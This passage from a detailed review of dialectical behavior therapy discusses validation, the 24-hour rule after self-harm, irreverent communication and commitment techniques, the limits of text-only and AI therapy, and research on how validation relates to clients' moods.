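| "You felt humiliated, and then you were furious with yourself for crying." | Feelings she has described | 2 | Telling him what happened |
| "At home, crying was the only thing that made the shouting stop. Of course you cried." | The crying, by its causes | 4 | Looking for causes instead of insulting herself |
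| "He read out your mistakes in front of everybody. That would hurt anyone." | The hurt | 5 | Trusting her own reaction to how he treated her |
| "Anyone would have cried." | The crying, as a reasonable response | 5, if true | Crying at work |
| "You want him to take you seriously, so it makes sense that you wish you hadn't cried." | Her regret | 5 | Wanting to handle it differently |
| "You went back and finished your work. Let's practice what you'll say to him on Monday." | Her persistence and her wish to do better | 6, partly by deed | Returning to a hard situation and practicing for it |

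"Anyone would have cried" probably sounds the kindest of the possible replies, but it fits her worst. It is probably false, since many people wouldn't have cried, and it dismisses her own view that crying hurt her standing with her boss. She could leave feeling that the therapist doesn't care about her job. He can avoid this by validating her hurt and her regret together, since the hurt was reasonable but crying didn't get her what she wanted.

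Her goals could reverse this judgment. If she has hidden every feeling for years and has been working on letting people see when she is upset, the therapist should warmly validate a few tears in a work meeting as small progress, even though her behavior was the same.

The last column of the table lists only possibilities, because what a reply rewards also depends on what the client is doing when she hears it. She cried on Monday and is telling the therapist about it on Thursday, so his warmth is more likely to encourage her to confide in him than to cry at work. If she had phoned him in tears from the office bathroom and got his warmest response of the week, he might have rewarded the crying. Her boss may also be rewarding it, for example by dropping his complaints whenever she cries. The therapist can then truthfully say that crying works in the short run, but wording his sympathy carefully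 won't stop her boss from rewarding it.

### The 24-hour rule

DBT has a strict version of the contingency rule for contact between sessions. *The 24-hour rule in DBT*, a training-course transcript from Psychotherapy Academy, explains that a therapist may not speak with a client outside scheduled sessions until 24 hours after her last life-threatening behavior, which includes suicide attempts and self-harm. The Carlat Report stresses that the restriction applies to the therapist and that somebody else should fill in, so that the client is never abandoned. Chapman's voicemail message tells clients to contact emergency services, call a crisis line or go to the emergency room if they have an emergency and can't wait for him to call back.

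The lecturer gives two reasons for the rule. Contact with the therapist might reward the self-harm. It is also too late to suggest a skill instead, because the client has already cut herself and feels better, so she sees the problem as solved.

The rule is compatible with Linehan's manual, in which, as Chapman quotes it, suicidal patients "must be told that they can call their therapists at any time," if a client can call at any hour before she acts and loses that access for a day afterward. This gives her a reason to call early. Vaughn wants clients to call while a problem is still small, which she compares to melting a snowball rather than a glacier. She also says the balance between lowering the risk of suicide and not rewarding suicidal behavior is sometimes very delicate. With a fixed rule, a tired therapist doesn't have to strike that balance in the middle of the night.

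But the rule makes the therapist unavailable at a bad time. Some of the adolescents Ratnaweera and colleagues interviewed felt unsupported while it was in force because they needed more support than usual. Past self-harm and suicide attempts predict later attempts and deaths, so their need was real. Chapman also cites some evidence that phone calls with clients may reduce suicide attempts, but that evidence doesn't show whether a one-day gap does harm.

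The claim that the client has solved her problem is convincing when she cuts herself and feels calmer. It is much less convincing when she has survived an overdose and still wants to die, because the overdose solved nothing and may have left her more ashamed and frightened than before.

The rule also applies even when the therapist's attention has nothing to do with the self-harm. Chapman has had to confront clients for calling too much far less often than he has had to encourage reluctant clients to call. He cites a study of clients with eating disorders in which fewer than half used phone coaching at all during 13 weeks of DBT. If a client cuts herself in secret and has never phoned, her therapist's attention can't be what keeps the cutting going, because she gets none for it. If she finally calls one night just after cutting herself, the rule would require her therapist to turn away the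 first request for help she has managed to make. She could also learn that she can keep her access to the therapist by not mentioning the self-harm.

Trainers and clinics apply the rule differently. The Psychotherapy Academy lecturer says it doesn't cover adolescents, but the London clinic used it with them. Neither the complaints nor the theory shows whether the rule prevents self-harm. To find out, researchers would have to compare clients who receive DBT with the rule to clients who receive DBT without it.

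Participant 14, who thought chain analyses had helped them stop self-harming, also found phone coaching "a bit invalidating sometimes." When they called for reassurance, the coach told them to use skills, though they wondered whether their own thinking was the problem. The coach would probably have helped more by first acknowledging the fear and then asking about skills, and the call would still have been short.

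### Which rules depend on something a therapist can see

Linehan's rules are explicit for a psychological treatment, because they specify conditions and what to do when those conditions are met. Some conditions are easier for a therapist to recognize than others.

| Rule | What the therapist can observe | What he still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Validate more early in therapy | The number of sessions so far | When the early period is over |
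| Validate more under stress | Diary card entries and recent events | How much stress this client can bear |
| Validate more on sensitive topics | Her past reactions to the topic | Whether a new topic is sensitive |
| Validate more with clients who withdraw | Silence, short answers, missed sessions | Whether her silence comes from hurt |
| Validate at once when she is nearly overwhelmed | Tears, freezing, sudden anger | How close she is, and whether she feels invalidated |
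| Return to change when validation lands | Whether she speaks, agrees or adds something | Whether she is ready |
| Alternate quickly when suicide is a near risk | What she says about her intentions and means | How near the risk is |
| Don't reward harmful behavior | That the behavior has just happened | Whether validation keeps it going |
| Validate small progress | What she did | Whether it brings her closer to her goals |
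| Wait 24 hours after self-harm | The time since the self-harm, if she reports it | Almost nothing |

The 24-hour rule is the most explicit of these because it ignores the behavior's function, meaning what the behavior does for the client. The objections to the rule come largely from the same omission. A therapist who asked about function before each call could make exceptions for the secretive client and the overdose survivor, but would then need the judgment that the fixed rule was meant to make unnecessary.

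Of the things the other rules depend on, readiness is probably the hardest to see. A client who says "Okay, fine" after a sympathetic remark may be ready to work, or she may be agreeing so that the conversation will end. With clients who show apparent competence, a therapist may also miss the point when he should have stopped pushing. Asking the client often helps, but some clients don't know how upset they are until hours later. Vaughn has noticed that clients often process a session late and start to wonder that evening about something the therapist said. By then the therapist will have gone back to pushing for change, believing that the client felt validated.

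A therapist may not respond even to a clear signal. Another young person in the London study, participant 18, described a therapist who would repeatedly ask "what do you need?" while the client was dissociated (feeling cut off from oneself or one's surroundings). Participant 18 would say, "I can't answer this right now," but the therapist would keep asking for too long.

This is one client's memory, and we don't have the therapist's account. But participant 18 hadn't rejected the treatment, since they also said DBT had made it easier to regulate their emotions. The interviewer worked for the clinic, and everyone in the sample had finished the program, so the participants probably complained less than a wider group of clients would have.

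If dissociating ends a difficult conversation, dropping the question could reward it, and the therapist may have been trying to avoid that. The rules allow a response between repeating the question and giving up on it. He could have said, "You can't answer that yet. Tell me one thing you can see in this room," and gone back to the question once the client could think. Another participant in the study said that grounding techniques, which turn attention to the body and the surroundings, helped them come back when they felt dissociated.

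"What do you need?" is a considerate question, and it may have been right the first time. But once participant 18 had said that they couldn't answer, the therapist ignored this by repeating the same question.

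## Irreverent communication and other ways of applying pressure

Most of the pressure to change in DBT comes through problem solving, which can be gentle. Therapists also use persuasion techniques to get clients to commit to a change, and they keep a blunter style, irreverent communication, for clients who are stuck.

### Problem solving

Psychology Tools' *Dialectical Behavior Therapy (DBT)*, a short guide for clinicians, describes problem solving as analyzing and accepting a problem, then coming up with solutions, weighing them and trying them out. Harned, Banawan and Lynch (2006) call the analysis the first and critical step. Analysis has to come first because the same behavior can need different solutions.

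Linehan's 1993 manual covers four kinds of solution, and Koerner's client Mark, who has a drawer of unopened mail, could need any of them. If he doesn't know how to ask a creditor for more time, he needs skills training, such as rehearsing the phone call with the therapist. If he knows how but shame stops him, he needs exposure, which means opening envelopes in the session until the dread wears off. If he believes that every letter is a demand he can't meet, he and the therapist can check that belief against the letters (cognitive modification). If a friend pays the bills whenever Mark avoids them, the friend might agree to help only after Mark has opened the mail (contingency management).

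A therapist who skips the analysis can push hard on the wrong problem. Coaching Mark on his phone manner, for example, would help him little if he is too ashamed to open the envelope.

### Getting a commitment

A solution only helps if the client carries it out, so DBT therapists ask for commitments, first to the treatment and then to particular changes. In a Guilford Press excerpt on DBT with adolescents, the therapist uses commitment strategies only after asking about the client's long-term goals, explaining the treatment and reviewing what each side agrees to do. By then he can connect each request to something the client has said she wants.

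The simplest technique is weighing pros and cons. *Treatment Strategies to Help Clients Build the Lives They Want (Part 2)*, an article from Behavioral Tech, the training organization Linehan founded, suggests asking about the benefits of acting on self-harm as well as the downsides. The benefits are real, and the client will think of them even if the therapist mentions only the downsides. But the therapist still argues for change. According to the clinical blog Practice Wisdom (2013), he stresses its advantages and works out answers to the client's reservations.

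He should also be candid about the drawbacks of treatment. According to a Psychotherapy Academy handout, DBT takes more time each week than ordinary CBT, and the therapist may keep returning to last week's life-threatening behavior when the client would rather talk about something else. A client who has agreed to this in advance is less likely to feel ambushed.

A therapist who plays devil's advocate argues, lightly, against a commitment the client has just made. Behavioral Tech's sample line is "Are you sure you're up for this treatment? It's a lot." The client might answer that it can't be worse than the emergency room. If the therapist replies that plenty of people feel that way until the skills group falls on a friend's birthday, the client might say she'd go to the party late. She has then given a reason and a plan, and she will find them harder to disown because they are her own. The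 therapist's objections have to be slightly weaker than her case for going ahead, because if they are too strong, she may agree and withdraw.

The next two techniques take their names from door-to-door selling. With the foot in the door, the therapist starts with an easy request, because people who have agreed to one thing are more likely to agree to another. In Behavioral Tech's script, the therapist asks whether the client would stop cutting for a month, then two months, then a year. With the door in the face, the therapist starts with a large request. He might ask a client to give up cutting for a year and, when she says this is ridiculous, ask whether she could manage until Thursday. She feels some pull to compromise because he has, and stopping until Thursday seems easier after being asked for a year. Neither technique is much use with a client who agrees to everything, because she will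 promise a year as readily as a week.

Therapists can also stress that the client is free to choose, while describing the consequences of each choice. Practice Wisdom explains that a client may have only one way to reach her goals, but she can choose different goals if she is unwilling to do what the current ones require. Suppose a client wants her children to live with her again but doesn't want to stop cutting. The therapist might say, "You can go on cutting, and I can't stop you. I don't know of any way to get the kids home while you do. You could decide to aim for something else." She will probably be indignant at the suggestion of giving up on her children, and her indignation is useful because it reminds her why she would bother to stop cutting. This depends on the therapist being right about the alternatives, and if he hides another way to get the children home, he is threatening her.

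### The forms of irreverence

Linehan covers irreverence in a chapter on style, separate from her chapters on validation and problem solving, because a therapist can solve a problem or ask for a commitment in either a warm or an irreverent style. She says irreverence is meant to get the client's attention, shift their emotional response, and get them to see a completely different point of view. She compares the effect to a train jumping its track. An irreverent remark may be funny, but it doesn't have to be.

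The manual's forms of irreverence suit different ways of being stuck:

| Form | Example | When it fits | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reframing in an unorthodox way | To a client who calls hitting her brother "setting a boundary": "Most boundaries don't leave bruises." | She presents a harmful act or idea as normal or sensible | What she said was painful but not harmful |
| Plunging in where angels fear to tread | "That's the third time you've mentioned the bridge. Are you thinking of jumping off it?" | Both people are avoiding a subject | The therapist causes distress without a reason for raising the subject |
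| Using a confrontational tone | "Nonsense. You were hung over every time you got fired." | The pattern is severe | He uses heavy force on a small lapse |
| Calling the client's bluff | "All right, I can give you the names of other therapists." | Her words don't match what she intends | She meant it |
| Changing intensity, or going silent | He speaks faster and more brightly, or he stops arguing and waits | The mood of the conversation is itself holding her back | Her sadness or worry fits the facts |
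| Claiming to be all-powerful, or helpless | "Do what I say and this will get better," or "I'm out of ideas. What do you suggest?" | She rejects every suggestion as hopeless | She concludes that he is arrogant or incompetent |

In a much-repeated DBT example, a client says, "I'm going to kill myself," and the therapist answers, "I thought you agreed not to drop out of therapy." The client probably expects alarm or comfort, but this unorthodox reframing treats suicide as breaking an agreement. The therapist still has to find out next what she plans to do and whether she has the means. The same line would be cruel to a client who was confiding that her suicidal thoughts had come back and frightened her, but that she didn't mean to act on them. The therapist wants her to tell him such things, and his reply would teach her not to do it again.

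Linehan gives more exact instructions for calling a client's bluff. The therapist should offer the client a way back, but not immediately. A timid therapist offers it while calling the bluff, which removes the pressure, and an angry or insensitive one forgets to offer it at all. When a client says she is quitting, for example, the therapist offers referrals, gives her a moment to think about that, then says he'd rather she stayed and asks what made today so bad. This lets her stay without admitting that she never meant to leave.

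The therapist also has to be fairly sure that the patient is bluffing. If she has no attachment to the therapy, she may take the referrals and leave. When the threat is suicide, she could die if he is wrong, so he has to assess the danger instead of betting that she doesn't mean it.

The most serious warning about irreverence is that a therapist may mistake his own irritation for a judgment about what the client needs, since the situations that invite an irreverent remark are often ones in which she has just frustrated him. DBT therapists therefore try never to be mean-spirited. They criticize the plan or the words rather than the person, so "that's a terrible plan" is acceptable and "you're being ridiculous" isn't. A therapist should also be able to explain, if the client asks, what is harmful about the pattern he has just mocked. A list of good irreverent lines won't help with this, because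 the same line can be right for one client and pointless for the next.

Linehan assumes that clients are both fragile and not fragile, and she directs irreverence at the part of the client that isn't. Irreverence is therefore close to level 6 validation, in which a therapist confronts a client because he believes she is capable. Therapists usually also put some validation around the hard remark. After telling a client that she'll have no friends left if she treats them the way she treats her sister, a therapist might add, without taking the remark back, that he is saying so because he likes her and wants other people to like her too.

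Therapists differ over how early to use irreverence. Some wait until the client trusts them. Others start in the first meeting, especially with adolescents, some of whom are relieved to find a therapist who doesn't sound like their previous ones.

### Why a surprising reply might work

Clients in DBT have often had the same painful conversation many times. A client who describes a failure expects criticism or pity, and either one sets off her usual reaction. A reply that is neither may shift her attention to working out what the therapist meant. For a few seconds she isn't dwelling on the failure and her usual reaction doesn't follow, so the therapist can suggest something else.

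This account is compatible with the broader theory. Lynch, Chapman and colleagues (2006), in *Mechanisms of change in dialectical behavior therapy*, attribute many of the treatment's effects to clients becoming less likely to act on the unhelpful urges that come with an overwhelming emotion. The aim is for them to do something useful while they still feel the emotion. Interrupting the urge with a surprise would be one way to help them do that.

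But this account claims both that an unexpected remark gets the client's attention and that she then does something better with it. The second claim needs its own evidence and is much harder to show, since people can also be startled into rage. Research on how DBT works gives little help. The chapter *Mechanisms of Change in Dialectical Behaviour Therapy* calls the area understudied. It lists better control of attention among four proposed mechanisms, but that means the client's own ability to direct her attention, which she might improve by practicing mindfulness with a therapist who never said anything surprising. When Harned, Banawan and Lynch select strategies that help with unmanageable emotion, they discuss chain analysis, mindfulness, validation and opposite action (acting against an emotion's urge), but not irreverence.

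The closest evidence on outcomes comes from studies of humor, which only partly overlaps with irreverence. *Humor in professional coaching*, a literature review, includes a questionnaire study of psychotherapy in which therapists' spontaneous humor was related to client outcomes. The reviewers note that the direction of cause is unknown. Therapists joked less with clients who had severe problems, as most DBT clients do, so the humor may have been a sign that therapy was going well rather than the cause.

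Researchers could test irreverence properly by training two groups of therapists in DBT, asking one group to leave irreverence out, and seeing whether that group's clients get stuck more often or for longer. Until then, the main support for irreverence is the experience of therapists who use it, and they are more likely to remember a remark that worked than a client who stopped coming.

### The warm style that irreverence depends on

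The opposite style, reciprocal communication, is warm and genuine, and it responds to what the client wants to talk about. It also includes self-disclosure, which many other therapies discourage. A DBT therapist may tell a client something about his own life or how he is reacting to her.

Therapists can use self-disclosure to show acceptance or to press a client to change. Köhler, Guhn and colleagues (2017), in *Therapeutic Self-Disclosure within DBT, Schema Therapy, and CBASP*, give an example of each. One therapist shows acceptance by saying "I really like working with you." Another tells a client who phones every day that he may get upset about the calls, and that he would regret this because he wants to keep supporting her by phone. He is pressing her to call less, but he does it by explaining his concern directly, where a more irreverent therapist might have joked about his phone bill.

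Köhler and colleagues cite two randomized trials outside DBT, which found that clients whose therapists disclosed more about themselves reported less distress and liked the therapist more. Nobody had tested the effect of self-disclosure within DBT when they wrote. They warn that the therapist's feelings can take over the conversation and that a disclosure can set off a crisis in the relationship.

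Irreverence depends on this warmth because the client has to guess why the therapist is being blunt. She is likely to hear contempt until she has some experience with him. The reciprocal style gives her that experience, for instance when he returns her calls, admits a mistake or says that he'd miss her.

Warmth also makes the surprise possible. If a therapist is always sarcastic, one more sarcastic remark gives the client nothing to work out.

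### Can clients tell what the therapist means?

*Irony detection in patients with borderline personality disorder* (Felsenheimer, Kieckhäfer and Rapp, 2022) tested whether people with the disorder recognize irony. It compared 30 patients from a German hospital ward that specialized in DBT with 30 healthy people of similar age, gender, education and verbal intelligence.

Each participant watched short videos that introduced a character in a café, then read text messages and that character's replies. Some replies were literal and others were ironic. "You are so lazy" was ironic praise when it answered "I went running today." "You are so reliable" was ironic criticism when it answered a message about being late. Participants saw ten replies of each of four types and decided whether each was ironic or literal. They also rated the sender's intent on a five-point scale from criticism to praise.

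The researchers measured how well people told the two apart with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of ironic replies called ironic) − z(share of literal replies called ironic)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who calls everything ironic gets no credit for the correct answers, and guessing gives a score of zero.

| | Patients | Healthy participants |
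|---|---|---|
| d′, ironic criticism against literal praise | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| d′, ironic praise against literal criticism | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Intention rating, literal praise | 4.52 | 4.70 |
| Intention rating, ironic praise | 3.56 | 4.01 |
| Intention rating, ironic criticism | 2.25 | 2.17 |
| Intention rating, literal criticism | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Overall, patients averaged a d′ of 1.00 and healthy participants 1.12. If the groups were alike, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. The gap is roughly half a standard deviation, so a fair number of patients scored higher than the typical healthy participant. The severity of borderline symptoms accounted for the gap.

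The other results are less expected. When participants had to choose between an ironic and a literal interpretation, the healthy ones leaned toward the mocking interpretation, while patients hardly leaned at all. Patients rated criticism about as critical as everyone else did, but they rated praise as less praising, especially ironic praise.

Most irreverent remarks aren't ironic in this sense. A therapist who says "You were hung over every time you got fired" means every word, and so does one who asks directly about the bridge. The experiment provides little evidence about whether clients misread such deadpan bluntness. They may still take it as contempt, but they would be misjudging the therapist's attitude, since his meaning is plain.

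Other techniques do depend on the client seeing that the therapist doesn't quite mean what he says. When he plays devil's advocate, he doesn't want her to give up. When he offers referrals to call a bluff, he hopes she'll refuse them, and when he claims to be infallible, he expects her not to believe him. A client who takes these remarks literally concludes that she isn't up to the treatment, that he'd be glad to see her go, and that he is a fool. An affectionate insult is ironic praise. Both groups found ironic praise harder to recognize than ironic criticism, and the patients heard less praise in it even when they recognized it.

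The study may have understated or overstated the patients' difficulty. The task may have been too easy to bring out larger differences, and the patients were on a ward that trains people to manage emotions and to tell their own feelings from other people's. But they were reading messages from a stranger in a story and were presumably calm, whereas DBT therapists use irreverence with clients they know, often when the client is upset. The study also had no comparison group with other psychiatric conditions, so the difficulty may not be specific to borderline personality disorder.

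Felsenheimer and colleagues point out that people with the diagnosis seem to understand metaphors normally, so they think the trouble comes from uncertainty about the speaker's intention rather than from nonliteral language in general. They advise therapists to say openly what they are thinking and to match their voice, face and posture to their words. This is hard to combine with Linehan's advice on calling a bluff, because a therapist who explains himself at once loses the effect. Even if he explains a minute later, some clients will believe until then that he wants them gone.

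### Irreverence without a voice or a face

A human or AI therapist who works only in text lacks many of the cues that show a client how to take a remark. *Emotion Talk in Psychotherapy*, a review of studies that closely analyze recorded conversations, describes therapists who challenged a client's emotion mainly by the way they spoke. They restated what the client had said, but with a higher pitch, a louder voice or a sudden change of intonation that didn't match hers. In writing, the same restatement would look like agreement.

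Tone of voice and facial expression can also soften a remark. *The Action of Verbal and Non-verbal Communication in the Therapeutic Alliance Construction* cites research linking certain vocal qualities to moments when therapist and patient were working well together, regardless of their words. In *The unbearable lightness of laughting*, a small study of smiles and laughter in trainee therapists' sessions, a therapist tells a new client that nothing is silly to say here, though it might still feel a bit scary, and smiles. The client laughs, and the therapist smiles a little more. Without the smiles, a nervous client could have heard the remark as a warning.

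Some of these clients have trouble recognizing irony in writing. The irony experiment applies better to text-only therapy than to in-person therapy, because its participants had only written replies to judge. A client who reads a typed "Fine, I'll send you some referrals" has no facial expression to help them recognize the irony.

Not seeing the therapist's face may sometimes help a client. Harned, Banawan and Lynch describe an experiment in which photographs of faces changed gradually from neutral to fully emotional. Participants with borderline personality disorder identified the emotion earlier than healthy participants did and were more sensitive to anger in particular. An older study found people with the disorder less accurate at naming anger, fear and disgust in still photographs, so the evidence is mixed. But if such clients do notice faint irritation, a written reply can hide a tired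 therapist's annoyance, as long as his wording doesn't reveal it.

Therapists can also apply pressure through typography when they write to patients. *Connected*, an Italian article on using internet tools in therapy, describes a patient who wrote to her therapist entirely in capital letters. He answered with a short message in all lower case to expose how theatrical hers was, like lowering one's voice when someone shouts. Such a reply is easy to misread, since people also write short lowercase messages when they are busy or don't care.

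Silence works poorly in text chat. A client in the room can see that the therapist is choosing not to speak, perhaps with a slight smile, but a client at a screen may think that he has been called away or that the connection has failed. A program that writes only in answer to her messages can't use silence at all, because she has to write before it can withhold a reply.

A therapist who works only by text can still draw on a shared history after a year of writing to the same client. A program that starts each conversation afresh has no such history, so its blunt remarks would always come from a stranger. It would have no record that she used to laugh at such remarks, or that the last person to call her plan ridiculous was her father.

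The text therapist also can't see how the client reacts to a remark. A therapist in an office who has gone too far may see the client's face fall and can correct the mistake within seconds. In text he finds out only if she writes back, and a hurt client may not. This makes calling a bluff especially risky. If he puts the referrals and the invitation to stay in one message, he makes Linehan's timid mistake, but if he sends the referrals and waits, she may close the window before the second message arrives.

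## What coded therapy sessions show about validation and client emotion

Linehan's advice to validate a distressed client before pressing for change is based on the assumption that validation calms people enough to think. Researchers can test this by watching recorded sessions, counting the therapist's validating replies, and comparing the counts with changes in the client's mood. No one did this for Linehan's six levels of validation until more than 20 years after her treatment manual was published.

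### A scale for counting validation

Amanda Carson Wong, a graduate student at Rutgers University whose name also appears as Carson-Wong, built the DBT-Validation Level Coding Scale for her master's thesis. Raters use it to record which levels of validation a therapist uses in an individual session and how the client seems to respond.

She tested whether raters agreed with each other by calculating an intraclass correlation (ICC) for each item. In its simplest form this is

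ICC = variance between sessions / (variance between sessions + variance from rater disagreement)

so it equals 1 if all raters give each session the same score, and it approaches 0 as the scores come to depend on who is rating. She also surveyed expert DBT clinicians to find out whether the items covered what they should, which researchers call content validity.

| Item | Agreement between raters (ICC) | Good content validity? |
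|---|---|---|
| Level 1, listening | 0.771 | Yes |
| Level 2, reflecting | 0.738 | Yes |
| Level 3, voicing the unspoken | 0.623 | Yes |
| Level 4, validating by causes | 0.914 | Yes |
| Level 5, validating by present facts | 0.836 | No |
| Level 6, radical genuineness | 0.831 | Yes |
| How the client seems to respond | 0.900 | Yes |

Raters agreed least about level 3, probably because they had to decide whether the therapist had gone beyond what the client had already said. They agreed surprisingly well about level 1, listening, which leaves little trace in a transcript, though someone watching a session can see whether the therapist is paying attention.

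The level 5 result is more worrying because raters agreed well with each other about an item that the experts didn't accept as a good measure of level 5. High agreement therefore doesn't show that raters are measuring the right thing. At level 5, a therapist goes from calling a response understandable to calling it sound. Raters could agree because they all give credit for any reply that calls a feeling normal, or because they all take the client's word for the facts.

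### More validation did not mean a better mood

In her doctoral dissertation, *The effect of therapist use of validation strategies*, Carson-Wong (2016) applied the scale to 121 recorded sessions with 35 clients at a DBT training clinic. She compared the counts with changes in the client's positive and negative affect (pleasant and unpleasant feelings) during the session. She used hierarchical linear modeling to account for the fact that sessions with the same client tend to resemble each other.

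The total amount of validation had no significant relationship with changes in emotion, but more use of levels 4 to 6 was associated with a rise in positive affect and a fall in negative affect. More use of levels 1 to 3 was associated with a fall in positive affect and no change in negative affect. Level 6 by itself was associated with improvement on both measures, while level 4 by itself was associated with more negative affect.

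This fits Linehan's advice to validate at the highest level possible. A therapist who only reflects what a client says may leave her feeling that he understands the problem but won't help with it. If the lower and higher levels have opposite associations with mood, adding them together could also hide both associations.

A fall in positive affect here may only mean a smaller rise than other clients had. If most clients' moods improved during their sessions, a client whose therapist mostly reflected could also have left happier than she arrived, but by less than the others.

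Chance may also explain some of the results. Testing six levels, two groups of levels and a total against two kinds of affect makes 18 possible comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about one of them would be significant even if validation had no relationship with mood. Chance can't easily explain the whole pattern, but it could explain the level 4 result. The favorable result for levels 4 to 6 together is also less certain than it looks. Level 4 went with more negative affect, so the improvement probably came from levels 5 and 6, and the scale may not measure level 5 properly.

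Carson-Wong found no significant change in how much therapists used the levels over the course of treatment. This doesn't show whether the therapists followed Linehan's rule that clients need more validation at the start, because the rule concerns the ratio of validation to pressure, and the scale measures only validation. A therapist who validated equally often in the second week and the fortieth, but asked for much less change in the second week, would have followed the rule.

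### What a session total can hide

The level 4 result looks like a warning against telling clients that their reactions make sense given their past. It may instead show that therapists say such things to clients who are already upset. Take an invented clinic where every quantity is in standard deviations, and where "upset" means how distressed the client becomes partway through the session:

level 4 use = 0.5 × upset + other influences

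final negative affect = 1.0 × upset − 0.3 × level 4 use + other influences

In this clinic level 4 validation helps, because each additional unit lowers the client's final distress by 0.3. But a researcher who knew only the level 4 counts and the final distress would find a slope of

−0.3 + (1.0 × 0.5) = +0.2

and would conclude that level 4 makes clients feel worse. Comparing the client's mood at the end with her mood at the start removes the distress she brought with her. It doesn't remove distress that began 20 minutes into the session, when the chain analysis reached the overdose.

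Level 4 could also cause distress directly, since explaining a client's fear by her childhood makes her think about her childhood. Or the therapist could be using level 4 when level 5 was the correct reply, like the therapist who forgot a phone call and attributed his client's anger to her parents. That client would have good reason to leave the session angrier. Counting level 4 replies can't distinguish these cases.

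Researchers could begin to separate them by recording the order of events. The therapist's reply can't have started the client's crying if she was already crying before he spoke, but it may have if she was calm until he mentioned her father. The scale's item on how the client seems to respond could help, especially since raters agreed on it so well, but they would need to score it after each reply rather than once per session.

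The good result for level 6 has the same weakness. Therapists may be more relaxed, frank and demanding with a client who is having a good day, just as therapists in the humor research joked less with clients who had severe problems. In that case, frankness would be associated with good moods without causing them.

Even an exact measure of how each reply changed a client's mood would not show whether mood is a good guide to progress. When Koerner's client Mark opens his first envelope in a session, he may go home exhausted and ashamed, even though it is the most useful thing he has done in months. He and his therapist would both have felt better afterward if they had talked about football instead. DBT therapists deliberately bring up self-injury when clients would rather discuss something else, so a drop in mood is sometimes part of the treatment.

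### Asking clients how validated they felt

Clients can also rate the therapist's validation themselves. Benitez, Cheavens and colleagues (2019), in *The within-person effects of validation and invalidation on in-session changes in affect*, collected such ratings from 52 clients during sessions 3 to 7. They separated two things that a simple correlation mixes together:

client's rating for a session = her own average + that session's difference from her average

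One client might usually rate her therapist 6 out of 10, and another 9. The second may be a more cheerful person, who would report less distress whoever treated her. But if the first client gives an 8 one week and leaves that session less distressed than usual, her general cheerfulness can't explain the higher rating or the lower distress, because the comparison is with her own usual sessions.

Clients had less negative affect after sessions in which they felt more validated than usual, and more after sessions in which they felt more invalidated than usual. Neither rating was related to positive affect, which differs from Carson-Wong's results. The link between validation and lower negative affect was stronger in clients with more borderline features, as the biosocial theory predicts. The journal later corrected one of the paper's tables, which had wrongly marked some values as statistically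 significant.

Comparing each client's sessions with one another controls for differences between clients, but not for changes in a client's life from week to week. A client who got a job on Monday may arrive on Thursday in a good mood, rate her therapist highly, and leave happy. Relief at the end of a session may also make her remember him as a better listener. And clients can feel validated by things that Linehan wouldn't count, such as a therapist agreeing with a false belief that the neighbor is a poisoner. Benitez and colleagues define validation as accurately reflecting someone's inner experience, which is close to Linehan's level 2 and leaves out whether the response is justified.

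Their result is still hard to reconcile with Carson-Wong's finding that more use of the lower levels of validation didn't go with less distress. Feeling understood may depend little on how often a therapist reflects, since a client may remember one accurate reply and not notice many routine ones.

*An Examination of Observer-Rated Validation and Invalidation* (2016), an Ohio State University dissertation, found a less encouraging result in observers' ratings of 62 client-therapist pairs at three graduate training clinics. In the DBT clinic, clients whose therapists validated them more had worse depression at the next session than their earlier symptoms predicted. Across all three clinics, clients whose therapists invalidated them more also had worse depression than predicted.

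The first finding could mean that validation by DBT therapists was harmful, but it could also result from therapists adjusting to their clients. The dissertation found that therapists were more validating with clients who were less sociable and less able to pursue goals, and more invalidating with clients who were impulsive or had more borderline features. If a therapist validates more when he sees a client withdrawing and losing direction, he will often be validating just before her depression gets worse. This is the problem in the invented clinic, and the dissertation gives some evidence that it really occurs.

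The same doubt applies to the invalidation finding, because impulsive clients may be both harder to treat kindly and more likely to get worse. Still, clients with more borderline features received more invalidation, which is uncomfortable because Benitez and colleagues' results suggest that these clients stood to gain most from validation.

Observed validation wasn't significantly related to empathy or to the therapeutic alliance (the bond between client and therapist and their agreement about the work). Validation in DBT is supposed to include empathy, so therapists who validate a lot should also score well on empathy. Perhaps the raters were counting validating phrases from therapists who hadn't understood their clients well.

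### Validation in the laboratory

Researchers can avoid the problem of therapists adjusting to clients by deciding in advance who gets validated. In *The who and what of validation*, 126 students at a Toronto university imagined themselves in two recorded stories, one about their mother's disappointment with their exam marks and the other about embarrassing themselves at a job interview. After each story, they rated 12 emotions, and a computer displayed a fake ten-second analysis of their answers.

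The computer then named the student's strongest emotion. In the validating condition, it added that 90 percent of others had reported similar feelings, and in the invalidating condition, that only 10 percent had. The message stayed on the screen for ten seconds. Each student received one message of each kind, in random order. Throughout, they turned a dial to show how they felt, from 0 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), while sensors recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with arousal.

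| Average dial reading | Validating condition | Invalidating condition |
|---|---|---|
| During the story | 4.07 | 4.34 |
| During the message | 4.21 | 5.46 |

The students felt much better after the invalidating message. They felt hardly better after the validating one, and that change wasn't significant. The researchers suggest that any message was a relief after the story, and that the invalidating one may also have interested or surprised the students. DBT therapists explain irreverence in a similar way. However, "only 10 percent of others" is a mild way to invalidate someone, since some people may take it as a compliment to have an unusual feeling.

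Students who had more trouble managing their emotions in daily life gained more from validation if their strongest feeling was shame or sadness, and less if it was fear. Each additional point on the questionnaire about managing emotions went with a gain on the dial that was 0.02 larger for shame and sadness and 0.03 smaller for fear. A student who scored 20 points higher than another would have gained about 0.4 more if ashamed or sad and about 0.6 less if frightened. Only eight students had anger as their strongest emotion when they were validated, so the experiment provides little evidence about anger.

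The researchers think shame may respond well because an ashamed person believes something is wrong with her in particular, and hearing that nearly everyone felt the same contradicts that belief. Telling a frightened person that everyone else is frightened may confirm that there is something to fear. A level 4 reply, which explains the fear in terms of the person's past, would avoid this. The researchers themselves suggest that such clients may do better with direct challenge or exposure when they are afraid.

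The 90 percent figure was also invented, and no category of emotion accounted for more than about 35 percent of the students' strongest feelings. Linehan requires a validating statement to be true, so by her definition the computer wasn't validating anyone, even if students felt validated. A student who is sad about an imaginary interview is also very different from a suicidal client. The heart rate and skin results didn't vary with students' trouble managing emotions, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests they ran, so the differences between emotions need to be replicated before a therapist relies on them.

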